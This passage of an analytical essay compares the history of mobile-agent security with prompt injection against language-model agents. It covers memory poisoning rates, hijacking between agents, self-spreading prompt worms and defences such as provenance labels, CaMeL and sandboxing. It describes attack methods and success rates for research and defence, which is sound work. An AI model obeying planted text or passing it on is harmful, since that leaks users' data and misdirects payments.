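Suppose the supplier's agent sends a signed "inform" that the chairs will arrive on Friday, although the supplier has none in stock. The message passes every check in the table. The signature is useful only later, as evidence that the supplier made the promise. An arbitrator like Vlcek and Zach's could do more by holding the payment until the chairs arrive.

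An agent can follow FIPA's rule and still mislead the buyer. The supplier's agent might truthfully report that $90 is its lowest price for this model but leave out that it sells the same chair under another name for $60. FIPA's definition requires the sender to believe what it sends, but doesn't require it to mention everything the buyer would want to know.

A language-model agent can send a false statement that nobody intended. The model may invent a delivery date, and the runtime will sign it like any other text. A signed message can also contain a prompt injection that the sender copied from a web page.

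## Can an honest agent be turned against its owner by what it reads?

Farmer and colleagues described an intrusion-detection agent that a host could turn into a spy by swapping two addresses in its state. The attack was especially dangerous because the agent needed more rights at home than anywhere else. At home it had to write its findings into a protected database, whereas any ordinary user could list the programs on a suspect machine.

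Vigna thought this kind of "brainwashing" was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect and prevent. Researchers had proposed examining the agent's state and route, which could catch some cases.

### State appraisal and path histories

A host could also use the state appraisal tests to decide which rights to give the agent. Jansen and Karygiannis explain that both the agent's author and its owner could supply tests. The author knew which states the program should never reach, while the owner typically wanted to limit costs or liability. If the agent's state broke an invariant, a condition that must always hold, the agent got no rights. If the state failed a weaker condition, the agent might still get some.

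For the data-collecting agent, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Supplied by | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery address belongs to the sender | Author | No rights |
| The agent is at home and has a list to deliver | Author | Ordinary rights, but no access to the database |
| The agent has visited no more than 50 machines | Owner | No rights |

The agent with the swapped addresses fails the first test. But if the intruder instead deletes one malicious program from the list, the agent passes every test and reports that the machine is clean. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, the developers of state appraisal acknowledged that it might not always be possible to tell deceptive results from normal ones. An agent can also have far too many states for its author to consider. Twenty true-or-false variables already give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

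A path history records where the agent has been. Each host signs an entry with its own name and the name of the next host, and links it to the previous entry, as in the chained signatures that protect an agent's results. With a path history, however, both the owner and the next host read the record. If the next host distrusts an earlier one, it can refuse to run the agent or limit the agent's resources.

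A path history cannot stop a host from tampering with the agent, but it may deter one, because the host cannot later deny that it handled the agent. Checking the history takes longer with each host the agent visits. If each host on a route of 20 checks every earlier host's entry, they make 190 checks in total.

In the spying example, a path history would have added little, because the home host had itself sent the agent to a suspect machine. The host could have refused the returning agent any rights, but then the agent could not have delivered its list.

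### Instructions and data in one input

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's task and everything the agent has read as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train the model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text in an email or a web page. Prompt injection can succeed because the model has only learned this priority, and nothing in its design enforces it.

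Shi and colleagues argue that a perfect filter for prompt injections is impossible because it would have to determine whether any given input could make the agent depart from its intended behavior. Like their proof about forbidden actions, this argument rules out only a perfect method, so an imperfect filter could still be useful.

A malicious host could turn a mobile agent against its owner because the host controlled the agent's execution. A website that just answered the agent's queries had much less influence, because false data could only make the agent follow paths that already existed in its code. If United's database returned a false fare, the flight-search agent might book with the wrong airline, but it would not start forwarding its owner's mail, which its author had never programmed it to do.

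The same reply can give a language-model agent a new goal, which the agent may pursue with any tool it has. A product review or a calendar invitation can do the same if the agent reads it.

Ordinary programs sometimes had a similar weakness. If a program ran its input as a command, anyone who could supply the input could take control. Programmers can usually fix this by keeping commands and data apart. That separation is much harder inside a language model, because the process that lets it understand an email also lets the email influence what it does next.

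OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser a higher-value target. Tech Digest quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But training helps. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful injections, and used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model directly.

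### Attacks through the screen

An attacker can also reach the model through pictures. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source agents that operate Android phones. Each agent runs on a PC, takes a screenshot of the phone at every step, uses a model to choose the next action, and sends the resulting taps and text to the phone. The researchers assumed that the user had already installed a malicious app, and tried each of seven attacks 20 times on each agent.

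In one attack, the app displayed text too faint for a person to notice. All six models tested read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. Hidden text can therefore reach a model's input, but the test does not show how often an agent would obey it, because a trial counted as a success whenever the model read the text.

They also demonstrated a complete takeover of one agent, AppAgent. The user had asked it to send a message on WeChat, but the malicious app tampered with what the agent saw, and the agent typed the attacker's text instead. A conventional programming flaw then caused the PC to run part of that text as a command, which gave the phone app control of the computer.

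According to the paper's abstract, a malicious app can do this without any privileged permissions, but the paper's list of permissions contradicts that claim. Only one of the seven attacks needed none. It stole text that the agent was typing, and it succeeded in every trial against three of the five agents. The takeover needed permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. Users often grant these permissions, so the attack is still realistic. The agent's developers could block the last step completely by fixing the flaw on the PC.

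### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve the relevant ones at the start of another. Text planted in these notes can influence the agent long after the original web page or email has left the model's input. This attack, called memory poisoning, resembles the altered state of a mobile agent more closely than a single prompt injection does. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents the user's preferences and asks for invoices to go to another address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might leak every later one too.

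Yang and colleagues measured this with tasks from AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack work. They joined the tasks into sequences of sessions, gave the agent a fresh input for each session, and planted the attacker's text in a single tool result. After that session, only the agent's memory could carry the text forward. They ran the agent on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. In a second round, another model rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

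The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. The last column comes from longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work and began after about 50 harmless conversations, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

| Memory system | Original text | Rewritten text | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
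| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the original text in some form, so the differences arose mainly after storage. A-MEM retrieved the text in 89.8% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 23.4% of those, or 21% of all later sessions. Graphiti retrieved it in only 33.4% of sessions because it returned short facts about how things were related instead of full records. When Graphiti did retrieve the text, the agent was about as likely to act on it as with A-MEM, so it did so in 8% of all later sessions.

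An agent that obeyed the planted instruction could also make the problem worse by saving a note about what it had done. The next session would then retrieve both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it.

Agents that resisted at first were not necessarily safe. With Graphiti, the rewritten text succeeded immediately in only 4% of runs but affected a later session in 30%. A developer who tested only the session when the text arrived would have missed most of the harm.

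These rates are more credible than some earlier ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack whose inventors reported getting text into memory over 95% of the time and succeeding over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised conditions. Developers can't simply make agents remember less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving notes more aggressively gives attackers more opportunities but also improves performance on long tasks.

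### Hijacking between agents

When agents work in a team, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents in which the attacker controlled some of the text the agents processed, but none of the agents. Direct injections succeeded 19% of the time, and injections passed between agents in messages succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that cascaded through the system succeeded 28% of the time and did the most damage. An agent could also weaken another without giving it any instructions, by sending replies so long that they pushed the receiver's own rules out of its input.

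Other systems held up better. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In a system where a main agent coordinated several others over A2A, one injection failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

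Five failed attempts are therefore weak evidence of safety. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. This equals 60% when *p* is about 6%. At that rate, five attempts in a row will all fail nearly three quarters of the time. Repeated messages in one conversation are probably not independent, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a clear advantage over a tester who stops after five.

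Some apparent hijacking between agents happens because a single model call controls both. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) planted text in what one robot, Alice, observed, and a second robot, Bob, carried out the attacker's work in all five runs. The same call controlled both robots, and its input contained both sets of observations. Separate calls would at least have kept the planted text out of the input that determined Bob's actions.

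### Filters and labels for memory

The closest modern counterpart to state appraisal is a filter that checks each new note before the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such filters were much less effective against attacks that went beyond directly corrupting an entry. Yang and colleagues explain that a filter may accept notes that do harm only in combination, or only when a particular subject comes up later. Similarly, the doctored list of programs had passed the old tests because nothing about it looked wrong.

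Tracking where each memory entry came from avoids the need to recognise harmful text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a monitor that labels every entry with its origin, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside source. Anything the agent derives from outside text keeps the outside label. Otherwise, a malicious web page that the agent summarised in its own words would look like the agent's own idea.

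The agent can still use an outside entry to answer a question. But if a payment, a settings change or a data transfer depends on such an entry, the monitor blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the critical detail, such as the payee, or the user approves that exact action. Agreement among web pages does not count as confirmation, however many agree.

Labels are more precise than a path history, which applied to the whole agent. With labels, an agent that has visited a malicious page can keep the right to make payments, as long as the payment details come from somewhere else.

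In tests with eight models, no attack succeeded against Louck's design, while up to 68% succeeded against other kinds of defence. One of those defences tracked data only within a single session and assumed that the memory was clean. Louck also reports no loss of usefulness, but the legitimate tasks that relied on outside information came with confirmation from trusted sources, which many real tasks lack. If a plumber's invoice is the only source for the bank details, the user will have to approve the payment.

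The result also depends on correct labels, which Louck assumes. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label the tool's output as trusted. The attacker would still need a second trusted source to confirm a payment based on outside text. The design does not stop poisoned notes from biasing the agent's answers.

### Limiting rights and separating planning from reading

Farmer and colleagues wanted an agent's rights to depend on its state, so that the data-collecting agent would have access to the database only when it was ready to deliver its list. A runtime can similarly withdraw rights after the model has read untrusted text, for example by stopping the agent from emailing strangers once it has opened a web page. The rule is easy to enforce, but it prevents some legitimate work. An agent that answers a customer's email has to read the email first, and that email is untrusted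 text.

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, allows finer rules by labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems that apply it to language-model agents. One of them, Fides, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and enforces the labels while the agent runs. With such labels, the runtime could let a customer's email affect the wording of a reply but not the choice of recipient. Tracking that influence through a language model is hard because any part of the input may affect any part of the output.

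CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a restricted program, largely avoids this difficulty by dividing the work between two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model sees the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. This resembles Farmer and colleagues' advice that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral host.

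Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the reading model extract the address, and sends the report there. Text in the email cannot add a step to this program, but it could supply a false address. Before sending the report, the interpreter therefore checks where the address came from and whether the policy allows that recipient.

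CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo. Its developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap would probably be wider for work that the agent cannot plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the latest email from a manager says, the plan depends on the email, and someone has to decide whether to trust it.

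### Worms and self-spreading prompts

Vigna warned in 2004 that mobile agents were suspiciously similar to worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Both triggered their own transfer to another computer and started running again there. A network of hosts that accepted agents would therefore have been a good place to launch a worm.

Language-model agents usually don't move between hosts, but a prompt injection can spread by making each agent pass it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, an experiment with self-copying prompts in email assistants, and to Prompt Infection, which spread through messages between models. The paper's own worm spread between different agent systems without human action and survived restarts because it was stored in files that the agents loaded automatically.

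In these attacks, the self-spreading prompt is only text, and the agents that read it carry out the attack and spread the prompt. The AI computer worm reported in June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) is different because it is a prototype of new malware.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. It tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps. In 2,250 trials across five models on an isolated network, an infected agent tried to get another agent to save the planted text among its standing instructions, act on it after a restart and pass it on. All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In all 90 follow-up trials, the saved text was still there after five restarts.

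The text spread furthest when it travelled in a form the models did not rewrite. The researchers followed each infection chain for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when agents recommended a malicious skill to each other and 4.1 when they shared a link, but only 3.0 when they repeated the instructions in their own messages. The instructions became vaguer and less authoritative with each retelling. A mobile agent or a conventional worm copies itself exactly, so its spread is not limited in this way.

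The researchers also projected how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents if each infected agent contacted five others in every cycle. Each infected agent would infect an average of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle with the most compliant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2 with the most resistant. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, between 37% and 58% of all agents would remain infected, because the worm could reinfect cleaned agents. The projection assumes that every contact is as risky as in the laboratory. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, since human users may notice strange messages and some operators change the default settings.

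There is no sign yet of such an outbreak. OpenAI found self-replicating injections in June 2026, when GPT-Red was attacking GPT-5.6 as part of its training, according to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report. In one case, a user asked the agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. Hidden text in the email made the agent reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, including the hidden text, so the next agent to read the thread would receive it too. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains its models against such injections.

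Zhang, Wei and colleagues tried several defences on four of the models. Without any protection, the worm succeeded against these models 65% of the time. Written rules in the agent's instructions reduced this to 37% at best, even when they told the agent not to change its own configuration at a stranger's request. Restricting shell commands stopped the harmful action completely, but the agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Sandboxing reduced all three steps (saving the text, carrying out the harmful action and passing the text on) to zero, because the agent's changes to its own instructions disappeared at the end of the session.

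OpenClaw already included this sandbox, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. None of 50 user configurations published on GitHub turned it on or restricted shell commands, though people who publish their settings may not be typical. Inconvenience was clearly a problem for some users. One operator complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to an older version.

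## Did poor security keep mobile agents from being adopted?

In 2004, Vigna gave ten reasons why mobile agents had failed, the last of which was that they resembled worms. By then, few people disputed that they had failed. Researchers and companies had built more than 100 mobile-agent systems, according to *Mobile Agents: Right Concept, Wrong Approach* (Johansen, 2004), but hardly anyone used them outside research. The people who had built them disagreed about how much security had to do with the failure.

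### What the builders blamed

In 1995 Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum of IBM published *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?*, in which they called security a "severe concern". Farmer and colleagues cite them for the view that security was the main obstacle to adoption. But they also found few benefits in using mobile agents.

Four years later, in *Mobile agent applications*, Milojicic asked five researchers and developers what was holding mobile agents back. Charles Petrie of Stanford pointed out that the IBM experiment had shown promise only for real-time control and remote instruments. He also quoted Chess, who had trouble finding any reason for an agent to visit several hosts, "except that it'd be a way cool thing to play with".

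Dag Johansen, who had helped build the Tacoma system, still considered security the main problem, especially protecting agents from their hosts. Chris Rygaard, the architect of Jumping Beans, also found security difficult, and for that reason expected customers to run the system only within a single company. Danny Lange, who had led the Aglets project, listed security among several unsolved problems, but conceded that ordinary client-server programs could do almost everything mobile agents could.

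David Kotz, who co-directed D'Agents, thought researchers had solved most of the problem of protecting hosts, at least in theory, and that many applications could avoid malicious hosts. It was harder to give people a reason to host strangers' agents. People who run a web server let strangers use their processor because they want them to see their content, but they gain nothing from running a stranger's agent that calculates digits of pi. Kotz's group had invited organisations around the world to run each other's agents, but only five participants had joined.

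Kotz and Gray (1999), in *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*, predicted that many major internet sites would accept mobile agents within a few years. They expected security to be good enough for many applications by then. They thought the most important hurdle was the lack of a "killer application", a use so attractive that people adopt a technology to get it. For any single task, a conventional program usually worked just as well. Sites that depended on advertising also had a reason to keep agents out, because agents do not look at advertisements.

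In September 2000, eleven researchers discussed the future of the field over dinner in Zurich. Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) report in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* that it became clear security was hard but "not always important". A company that controlled all the hosts and agents, for example, had much less to worry about. Gian Pietro Picco thought the agent systems discouraged developers, because anyone who wanted one feature had to install everything else as well. Harrison also took part, but the report blends the participants' comments, so it is unclear whether Harrison still considered security the main obstacle.

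### Four verdicts from 2004

Vigna presented the ten reasons at a conference on mobile data management, where Johansen, Roth and Gray also had papers. Only four of the ten are mainly about security: mobile agents were hard to authenticate, open to "brainwashing", unable to keep secrets and similar to worms. The other six are poor performance, the difficulty of designing, developing and testing agents, and the lack of a common infrastructure and a shared language. Vigna did not rank the reasons, and they overlap. For instance, Vigna thought a common infrastructure would be especially hard to spread because researchers had shown that existing agent systems were vulnerable.

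Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, observed that after almost thirty years the only widespread mobile agents were malware. This fits Kotz's explanation at least as well as it fits the security explanation. An ordinary mobile agent could go only where somebody had chosen to install a host for it, while a worm breaks in and so can spread even if nobody has a reason to admit it.

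Gray (2004) wrote in *Mobile agents: overcoming early hype and a bad name* that many software developers thought of mobile agents as only one step short of a virus. Even developers who knew better often saw no advantage over their usual methods. Gray blamed exaggerated early promises and an unfortunate name, but accepted that the concerns about security, efficiency and convenience were legitimate.

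Johansen blamed the research community, arguing that too many groups had built yet another Java system instead of working on hard problems such as security and fault tolerance, and that they had never agreed on a standard. Johansen still believed in moving code between machines, and expected the idea to return under another name as part of web services. This was a fair guess, since companies now routinely send programs to cloud providers' machines to run, although these programs seldom determine where they run next.

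In 2018, almost 19 years after publishing the report by Jansen and Karygiannis, NIST withdrew it. The only reason NIST gave was that today's technology is more complex. It did not mention the failure of mobile agents or any fault in the security advice, so the withdrawal does not settle whether poor security kept mobile agents from being adopted.

### Mobile code that spread anyway

If poor security was the main obstacle, mobile agents should have done well inside companies that owned all their hosts, since malicious hosts were hardly a concern there. Other kinds of mobile code should also have failed, unless they were much safer.

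Companies seem to have made little use of mobile agents. Kotz and Gray had expected company networks to adopt them first, but Milojicic found few industrial deployments in 1999, and Vigna saw no great improvement five years later. Some companies may have used agents without publicising it, so this is only moderate evidence of low adoption.

The evidence from other mobile code is better. Majewski (1995), a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, replied to the IBM paper that people already downloaded programs and ran them without reading the code. Vigna points out that other forms of mobile code, such as applets, JavaScript and database queries, were widely used. Chess wrote in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems* that mobile code was becoming so popular that security experts could no longer simply tell people not to allow it.

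Petrie's example was Microsoft Word, whose documents can contain small programs called macros. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world in Word macros, but people kept using Word. Petrie concluded that users worry less about security if an application is useful enough.

These successes show only that people will accept a risk to the machine that runs the code. An applet normally has no secrets to hide from the user's computer, and its author loses little if the user tampers with it. The malicious-host problem therefore hardly arose. But researchers had no general answer to it, and it could still have hindered the adoption of agents meant to shop or sign contracts on competitors' machines.

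The incentives also differed. Someone who ran an applet usually wanted what it did, whereas a mobile agent's host took a risk for someone else's benefit. If running a stranger's code has a one in 10,000 chance each week of causing $20,000 in damage, the expected loss is $2 a week. A user who gets $10 a week of value from the code will accept that, but a host that gets nothing will refuse, even if better security reduces the expected loss to two cents.

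Security problems did later lead vendors to drop or restrict some of this code. In the 2010s browser makers dropped support for Java applets, partly because of their security record, and in 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default. By then people had been using both for about two decades or more.

### Language-model agents

Researchers demonstrated prompt injection, the main weakness of language-model agents, before most people had used such an agent. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which one injection method, HouYi, succeeded against 31 of 36 real applications built on language models. Anthropic released MCP the following year.

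By early 2026, MCP's registry listed more than 3,000 public servers, and more than 50 organisations had deployed A2A Agent Cards. Neither figure measures the number of users, since a listed server may be unused, and MCP's download numbers include repeated downloads by automated systems. Together, they still suggest far wider use than mobile agents ever had, while Kotz's international network had five nodes.

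Research interest has grown as well. Petrova and colleagues found that papers on FIPA's language and other agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at 44 per 100,000 computer science papers. Papers using the term "agentic AI" reached 807 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. The comparison is rough because "agentic AI" is a much broader and more fashionable term.

Their explanation for FIPA's failure on the open web has little to do with security. FIPA's platforms were complex and fitted badly with the web, and even agents that followed the standards needed extra agreements before they could work together. The agents also lacked the general reasoning ability to do anything worth the effort. Language-model agents reason much better and communicate through ordinary web requests.

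This account is plausible, but the survey compares generations of agents only by how they share meaning, exchange messages, reason and find each other. Because it doesn't compare their security, it was unlikely to identify poor security as a cause, even though FIPA's security standard had lapsed.

Vigna's list allows a broader comparison, although some of the judgements in the last column are debatable:

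| Vigna's reason | Mobile agents in 2004 | Language-model agents in 2026 | Still a serious obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | Moving code and state usually cost more than a remote call. | The agent usually stays in place. Model calls are expensive, but users pay for them. | Mostly no |
| Hard to design | Designers could not easily foresee which components would interact. | The model chooses tools as it works. | Mostly no |
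| Hard to develop | Agents had to cope with unpredictable hosts, and the development tools were often prototypes. | The developer chooses the runtime, and the model can use unfamiliar tools. | Mostly no |
| Hard to test and debug | An agent could visit hosts in any order. | The same task can go differently on every run. | Yes |
| Hard to authenticate and control | An agent had several identities, from its developer to its last host. | A service may have to identify a user, an agent and its sub-agents. | Yes |
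| Brainwashing | A host could alter the agent's code or memory. | Text on a web page can redirect the agent. | Yes |
| No secrets | A host could read any key the agent used. | The runtime can withhold keys from the model, but the model provider still reads the text. | Partly |
| No common infrastructure | Every host needed special software. | Agents use the existing web. | No |
| No shared language | No vocabulary had won wide acceptance. | Models interpret ordinary language, though not always correctly. | Mostly no |
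| Similar to worms | A network of hosts could also spread malicious agents. | Self-spreading prompts have worked in experiments. | Yes |

The five problems that have largely gone away are mainly about usefulness or convenience. All four security problems remain at least in part, and brainwashing has become easier. People adopted language-model agents anyway, so poor security alone does not prevent adoption, at least when an agent is useful enough and the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit.

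Remote procedure calls generally outperformed mobile agents, but usefulness can outweigh poor performance. Calling a large model takes far more computation than a remote procedure call, and users accept this because the agent can do work that conventional programs could not. Kotz and Gray admitted that conventional programs could do most of what mobile agents did.

Security may still have had some effect on whether mobile agents were adopted. They offered so little benefit that even a modest risk could have put off an undecided company. But even a perfectly secure mobile agent would have needed somebody willing to host it and a task that justified the trouble.

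Poor security may also affect which kinds of agents spread. An agent that works for one user or company, with tools its operator has chosen, avoids many of the problems of dealing with strangers. Rygaard expected mobile agents to start within single companies, with only limited use between businesses. Petrova and colleagues consider consent across organisations one of the problems that most hinder deployment today. If one company's agent passes a job to another's, which passes it to a third, the user may never have approved the third company. A2A has no standard way to pass on the limits of the user's consent.

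The lack of a payment system was another old obstacle to open networks of agents. In 2025, Mastercard, Visa, and Stripe (with OpenAI) each announced a payment system for agents, which could give websites a reason to admit agents that ignore their advertisements. MCP came out before all three systems, so agents did not need them to start using tools. Payment may matter more for agents that trade with strangers, because it gives the strangers a reason to take the risk.
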